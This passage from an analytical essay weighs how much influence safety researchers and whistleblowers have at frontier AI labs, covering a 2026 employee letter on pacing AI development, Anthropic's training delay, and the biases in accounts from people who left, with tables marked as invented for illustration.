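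The letter asked very little of the signatories' employers, though it looks like an impressive show of staff power. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. A company could therefore support it and keep training at full speed. OpenAI did support it, saying in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Amodei signed the letter himself, so it can't show that staff pushed a reluctant chief executive to act, although colleagues may have persuaded him before he signed.

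Altman made similar comments that month. After the Hugging Face attack, he told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). When Amodei's essay came out, Altman said OpenAI had already been discussing the question for weeks, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

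Six weeks before Coxon resigned, Amodei had already endorsed the idea of pacing, and he took his essay's title from the staff letter. The essay's contents are also evidence against Coxon having prompted it. It makes one firm commitment, to admit evaluators, which Coxon isn't known to have asked for, and it rejects the halt he did suggest.

The resignation may have had more effect on the timing and the audience. Paddo counted 169 million views of Coxon's first post after five days, against 6 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks the post helped Amodei's essay to be well received by bringing safety concerns into the mainstream, which is plausible. A chief executive can write 3,800 words in four days if he has to, so Amodei might have waited longer or softened his language without Coxon.

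Paddo believes the post spread so widely because senior colleagues confirmed it, but the timing only partly supports this. Mills reported more than 115 million views on the evening of 9 September, so about two-thirds of the five-day total came before Amodei said anything. Hubinger had already replied by then and may have helped it spread. But the attack on Hugging Face had also made the subject much more vivid than it was when Leike or Sharma left.

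### Why agreement may not change the decision

Staff at OpenAI often had to persuade executives that a danger was real. Researchers at Anthropic don't face that obstacle to influence, because its leaders already believe it. But those leaders can accept everything their researchers say about the danger and still go ahead if they think stopping while other labs continue would make things worse.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose Anthropic's leaders care only about avoiding a catastrophe, and estimate its probability as follows:

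| | Rival slows down | Rival keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic slows down | 4% | 12% |
| Anthropic keeps racing | 6% | 10% |

Anthropic should slow down if its rival does, because 4 percent is better than 6, and race if its rival keeps racing, because 10 percent is better than 12. The 12 percent reflects the company's belief that the world is in more danger when a less careful developer leads. With these figures, slowing down is better only if Anthropic thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

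Suppose a researcher convinces the leaders that AI is twice as dangerous as they thought. Every number in the table doubles, but the comparisons come out the same way and the threshold is still 50 percent, so the company's decision doesn't change. To change it, she would have to persuade them that the rival will slow down too, or that if Anthropic slowed down alone, it would do less harm than they fear.

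Axios called the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, but this table doesn't show one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would rather race whatever the other does, whereas here each company would wait if its rival reliably promised to do the same. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma if the leaders also care about money and the profit from racing while a rival waits outweighs the extra two points of risk. Each company would then want to break its promise, so somebody would have to enforce the agreement. It therefore matters how much of Anthropic's reluctance comes from safety and how much from revenue, which outsiders can't easily determine.

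The 12 percent is the most questionable figure in the table. Coxon's complaint of excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China implied that Anthropic sets it too high. Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that his race to the top "still works to some extent" for a company that isn't leading, so falling behind does somewhat less harm to safety. Thezvi adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also encourages the others to race by racing to the front to set an example.

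### What Anthropic did alone that autumn

Amodei published this second essay on 30 November. By then Anthropic had taken some steps that didn't depend on its rivals, including the six-week delay in training its next model. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

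Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). Taking people away from capabilities work is a real sacrifice for the company. The pretraining delay also gave Anthropic time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. So paddo's claim in September that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "changed nothing" now looks too strong, although nobody has shown that Coxon caused any of these steps.

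A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to resume. The company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. Tech Trenches accepts that this makes the delay believable, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. But the delay applied to a future model, and Anthropic kept releasing models that earned money in the meantime. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

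The promise about evaluators has had mixed results. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which is useful information for anyone worried about recursive self-improvement. But thezvi writes that the commitment has "not entirely survived contact with reality", because labs also want to protect their intellectual property and have not given evaluators full employee access.

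Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. His position is in tension with Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for aligning superintelligence, though Amodei could reply that researchers still have time to find one. Thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic would notice if he were wrong.

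Anthropic also began a trial of a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security research may go ahead. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, and he has said that Anthropic may lengthen its own waiting period.

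## How far leavers' accounts can be trusted

Leike, Kokotajlo, Robinson and Coxon all left their jobs and then publicly criticized their employers. Disappointed people are more likely to do both, so the published accounts of a lab could be overwhelmingly negative even if most of its safety staff are satisfied. Leavers may also misremember what they once hoped for, and some benefit from a particular version of events. These are good reasons for doubt, but they weaken some claims much more than others.

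### Who leaves and who speaks

Suppose a lab has 100 safety staff, of whom 30 are disappointed with their influence and 70 are content. (All the numbers here are invented.) Fifteen of the disappointed staff leave, and so do 7 of the content ones, perhaps for a better salary or a spouse's job. Ten of the disappointed leavers then publish an account of their time at the lab, and one of the content leavers does too.

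| | Disappointed | Content | Share disappointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Leavers | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| Leavers who publish | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Staff who stay | 15 | 63 | 19% |

The bias compounds because disappointed staff are five times as likely as others to leave and, once they have left, nearly five times as likely to publish. Of the lab's 30 disappointed staff, 15 leave (50 percent) and 10 of those publish (67 percent). Of the other 70, 7 leave (10 percent) and 1 of those publishes (14 percent). Someone who read all 11 accounts would conclude that almost everyone at the lab was disappointed, even if every account was true.

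Published accounts are therefore close to useless for estimating how many safety staff are disappointed. But many of the important claims don't depend on that number. For example, OpenAI could have failed to give Leike's team the promised compute even if most of his colleagues were happy.

Even true stories can mislead when the people telling them are unrepresentative. If a lab refuses one request in ten, the people it refuses may be the ones who leave and write essays, and readers will rarely hear about the nine requests it granted. A leaver's story of a refusal is therefore good evidence that it happened, but not that the lab usually refuses requests.

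The problem shrinks as more people leave. By Kokotajlo's count, about 14 of OpenAI's 30 or so AGI safety staff had left by August 2024, more than twice the rate in the example. If nine of those 14 left disappointed (another invented number), they would make up 30 percent of the original group, even if all 16 who stayed were satisfied.

### Who keeps quiet

An equally simple example produces the opposite bias. Suppose that contracts, equity and fear of losing future work silence all but 2 of the 15 disappointed people among the same 22 leavers, while 4 of the 7 content leavers post a friendly farewell at no risk to themselves. Only a third of the published accounts are then negative, although about two-thirds of the leavers were disappointed. The public also hears nothing from the 15 disappointed people who stayed.

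Public accounts from people who left OpenAI may well have included too few critics until mid-2024, while the company's exit agreements made keeping equity conditional on not criticizing it. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, cites a forum post's estimate that more than 500 former employees were bound by such terms. Since then, leavers have had less to lose by speaking and a much larger audience, so the overrepresentation of critics may now be the bigger distortion.

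Speaking out is still risky, particularly for people who haven't left. According to AIWI, anonymous insiders disclosed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a custom version of ChatGPT to help find leakers. The tool could read internal Slack messages, documents and email, and the team used it to work out which employees had access to information that later appeared in the press. AIWI took this from public sources and did not ask the company about it.

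*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses why employees might censor themselves even when their company has invited outside reviewers to interview them. Some worry about breaching confidentiality agreements or exposing the company to legal trouble. A launch or a rise in the company's value can also reward the whole staff, so an employee who reports a problem may put her colleagues' money at risk as well as her own.

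The "Pacing the Frontier" letter gives a rough idea of how cautious current staff are. On the day it came out, 267 of its 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to the list preserved in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), even though the letter made a mild request that OpenAI endorsed and Amodei signed. Some of them may just dislike publicity, but a letter accusing their own employer of something would presumably have attracted fewer names.

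### Hindsight

Someone who leaves a lab angry may remember joining with higher hopes than she had, because that makes the company's failure look worse, or may remember having doubts all along, because that makes her look wiser. An error is hard to correct for when its direction is unknown, so the best remedy is to find something she wrote before she left.

Leike's 2023 remark that 20 percent was "not a small amount" is one such record. Most of the others have no comparable record. Kokotajlo described his "substantial hope" for OpenAI only in the month after he resigned, Adler recalled six months after leaving how seriously he had taken the charter, and Hitzig set out her expectations in the essay that announced her resignation. Their hopes are plausible, since people don't usually join a company expecting it to ignore them, but how high they were is mostly guesswork.

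Claims about what someone asked for can be more reliable, because the request may have been written down at the time. Turner wrote his 25-page proposal on military contracts while he still worked at Google DeepMind, so the evidence of what he wanted doesn't depend on his memory. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he says that he sent it to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, who passed it to senior policy staff, and that it then got no attention until Google signed a deal with the Pentagon.

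Turner also says that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't sign, and that they largely ignored his warnings. People tend to remember such exchanges more favourably to themselves after being proved right, and only messages from the time could confirm his account. He concedes that he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant. Someone trying to appear powerless would have left that out, though the belief is also flattering.

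Current employees were making similar complaints well before the best-known resignations. In March 2024, two months before Leike left OpenAI, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a study commissioned by the US government. The study quoted concerns that staff at several leading labs had shared in private, including one person's worry about a "lax approach to safety". Jeremie Harris, one of its authors, told TIME that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organizations would avoid catastrophe. These people still worked at the labs, so they can't have been complaining to justify having left. But Harris and his co-authors chose the excerpts and concealed which labs they came from, so nobody can check them against events.

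Murati and Sutskever also expressed doubts while they were still at OpenAI. Murati told staff in 2023 that she didn't feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", according to an article by the journalist Karen Hao that Nolan cites. The remark reached the public through later reporting, though, so the exact words may depend on somebody's memory.

The messages that Anthropic employees exchanged about Coxon's resignation don't have that weakness. Isaac and Conger reported in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that one employee wrote "It's what we've all been saying" in a group chat that the New York Times viewed. Another wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public". So at least some employees who stayed agreed with Coxon, and apparently had for a while. It's unclear how many, because "all" may mean only the people in that chat.

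### Interests

Amodei and Sutskever run competitors of OpenAI, and Leike went to work for one. Kokotajlo runs an organization that owes some of its prominence to the way he left. Someone in his position might find it awkward to admit later that his old employer had improved. Equity can instead discourage criticism, since Coxon and Sutskever both kept OpenAI shares that could lose value if people believed their accounts.

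Leavers who didn't join a rival are not reliably kinder about their former employers, which suggests that rivalry doesn't explain the criticism. Coxon said he was leaving the industry, and his charge that the companies were gambling with people's lives was much harsher than anything Leike wrote when he resigned. Kokotajlo put most of his family's wealth at risk to keep his freedom to criticize OpenAI, at a time when he had no public career to protect. That is strong evidence that he was sincere, but he could still have been wrong about the company.

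A better check is to compare a leaver's first statement with later ones, because the rewards for a good story usually come later. In 2024 Leike wrote only that his team was "sometimes" short of compute. Amodei's language may have become harsher as the rivalry grew, but his notes from OpenAI show that he already blamed Altman before Anthropic existed.

Company spokespeople have interests too, and outsiders should be at least as careful with their denials as with leavers' accounts. Kokotajlo claimed second-hand that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India. Microsoft denied it, but his claim turned out to be right.

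### Schulman's statement and the people who stayed

John Schulman, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, gave the most important contrary testimony. He wrote when he left that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for leaving, and that OpenAI's leaders had been "very committed" to investing in it, according to NBC DFW. In the invented example, he would be the one satisfied leaver who publishes.

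Schulman was in a good position to judge. He co-founded OpenAI, and The Decoder reports that he had been due to take over Leike's role. He was also joining a competitor where Leike already worked, so flattering OpenAI would have done little for him there. But co-founders have friends at the company and reasons to part politely. Six months later, Fortune (2025) reported that he was moving again, to the start-up founded by Murati, one of the executives who had reportedly refused compute to Leike's team. He evidently got on well with some of the people Leike had argued with, which could have made him a fairer judge of them or a more partial one.

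Schulman's statement contradicts less of Leike's account than it seems to. He said that OpenAI's leaders were committed to investing in alignment, but he didn't say how many chips they had provided or whether they had kept the 20 percent promise. He was also writing three months after Leike resigned, and the criticism in between could have made OpenAI more generous. But his statement carries considerable weight against the broader suggestion, drawn from Leike's account, that OpenAI's leaders didn't care about alignment.

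Staff who stayed could provide the best contrary evidence by describing decisions they had changed, but such accounts are hard to find. Hubinger said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but he didn't name a decision he had influenced. The people who tested GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI shelved it may have influenced that decision, but none of them is known to have said so.

The closest such account comes from outside the main labs. Shane Jones, who raised concerns about violent and sexual images from Microsoft's Copilot Designer, is apparently still at the company. Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some safety features, according to AIWI. However, Jones had also complained to the Federal Trade Commission and the US Senate, so his case is weak evidence of what an employee can achieve by persuading managers in private.

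Even if safety researchers who stay at labs often changed decisions, few accounts of their successes would appear. An employee who says "I stopped that launch" reveals confidential plans and embarrasses whoever wanted to go ahead. A stopped launch is also a less exciting story than a resignation. Outsiders can therefore infer very little from the lack of such accounts about how many insiders succeed.

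Current staff are often critical when they talk to reporters. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Isaac and Conger's sources said some staff were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards.

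Staying at a lab is poor evidence that a researcher is content. The writer Jasmine Sun has conducted long off-the-record interviews with researchers at frontier labs. Qureshi reports that the interviewees' motives range from optimism about AI to a belief that the technology is inevitable. Qureshi's summary is that they "acknowledge the risks, but they're building anyway". A researcher who thinks somebody will build AGI regardless has a reason to stay even if her bosses never listen to her.

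### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Few named accounts come from the other large AI developers. Turner's is the most detailed from Google DeepMind. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he explains that he first opposed Google's sale of cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security, and only later the Pentagon contract. His dispute was about what customers may do with AI, so it is little evidence of how the company treats an evaluator who wants to delay a model.

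An older case from Google gives a specific example of blocked research, which Kokotajlo and Brundage did not. Timnit Gebru, who worked on AI ethics there, had her manager's approval for a paper before executives blocked its publication, according to AIWI. The company then pushed her out. The case supports the general idea that companies suppress awkward research, but it can't show that OpenAI did.

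AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, 6 involving named people and 16 involving anonymous ones. Five of the anonymous cases, and none of the named ones, concern xAI. Its safety organization reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, and xAI did not act on their concerns about child sexual abuse material. An anonymous source on a team that small is easy to identify, which may be one reason so little has come out.

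Frances Haugen is the only named whistleblower from Meta in the collection, and her disclosures concerned Facebook, the social network. The main AI case is a leaked 200-page document that permitted chatbots to have romantic conversations with minors. Meta's chief ethicist was among those who approved it. The document is strong evidence of what the company allowed, but it doesn't show whether any employee tried to stop it.

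AIWI also reports that all six named cases led to some change at the company, but these cases are not a random sample. People who complain and change nothing are less likely to become well known or to end up in a collection like this one. This selection can make employees seem more influential, as well as more disappointed, than they typically are.

### Surveys of lab employees

A survey could avoid many of these problems by asking everyone, including people who would never write an essay. No survey of frontier lab staff about whether their companies act on internal concerns appears to have been published.

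AIWI has designed a survey with Coventry University that is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The core survey takes five minutes, and an optional extension takes another ten. The questions cover what concerns staff know about, what stops them from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated, and which channels are available. In June 2026 AIWI said a report was still to come.

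The survey's anonymity makes it hard to know who is answering. AIWI plans to screen out impostors by controlling how people reach the survey, looking for inconsistent answers, and asking trivial questions that only an insider could answer. It promises to collect no metadata, yet its checks include monitoring "metadata on survey completion". This inconsistency could discourage the nervous employees it most needs to hear from. Participation is voluntary, so people with a complaint may be more likely to respond.

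Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports on a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm. In it, 82 percent of respondents said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity or vesting.

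These figures are much weaker evidence about frontier labs than the headline suggests. The respondents were "AI workers", which could include people at any company that builds AI products. Their concerns could be about capability or accuracy as well as safety, so an engineer who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count. The question about staying silent also doesn't cover what happened when people did speak up. The marketing agency behind the survey benefits from producing numbers that journalists will repeat.

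Other surveys don't measure whether managers listen to researchers. Fortune (2026) reports that AI Impacts polled machine learning researchers in 2022, and the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that xAI's safety framework includes a plan to survey its own employees, but about future AI capabilities and benchmark results.

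The Future of Life Institute asked companies about their whistleblowing policies for *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all answered that their policies protect employees who report a concern in good faith without being certain of it. A company's description of its own policy can't show whether the policy works.

The labs could largely settle that by publishing how many concerns their staff raise and how the labs respond. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that when Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, wanted to see whether it committed the company to releasing such statistics. Some internal systems may already work well, but "neither insiders nor we know", according to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for more openness.

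### Which claims have the best support

The table ranks some of the main claims by the evidence for them, from strongest to weakest.

| Claim | Support | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tied vested equity to silence until 2024 | Documents and several sources, plus OpenAI's own retreat | Whether Altman knew |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India | Users' complaints from the time, several sources and Microsoft's confirmation | Who at OpenAI knew, and who objected |
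| The Superalignment team got far less than 20% of OpenAI's July 2023 compute | Several anonymous sources, no documents | The exact share, and how much OpenAI owed |
| Google let a detailed counterproposal lapse | One named witness, who wrote the proposal | How seriously policy staff considered it |
| Altman agreed to "pivot to safety" and little changed | One named witness, Kokotajlo | What Altman said and when |
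| Anthropic's staff face pressure to set aside what matters most | General impression, from Sharma | Which decisions he had in mind |
| OpenAI increasingly marginalized its AGI safety staff | General impression, from Kokotajlo | What they asked for and were refused |

A claim can become more credible without a new witness. Amodei's notes from the time support his account of the merger provision, which would otherwise be his word against another man's. Brundage's friendlier account likewise supports Kokotajlo's complaint about limits on publishing.

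Adding more people with the same impression helps less. Many employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, so the fear is unlikely to be confined to a few malcontents. Showing that executives made that choice would require a specific launch and a record of who objected to it.
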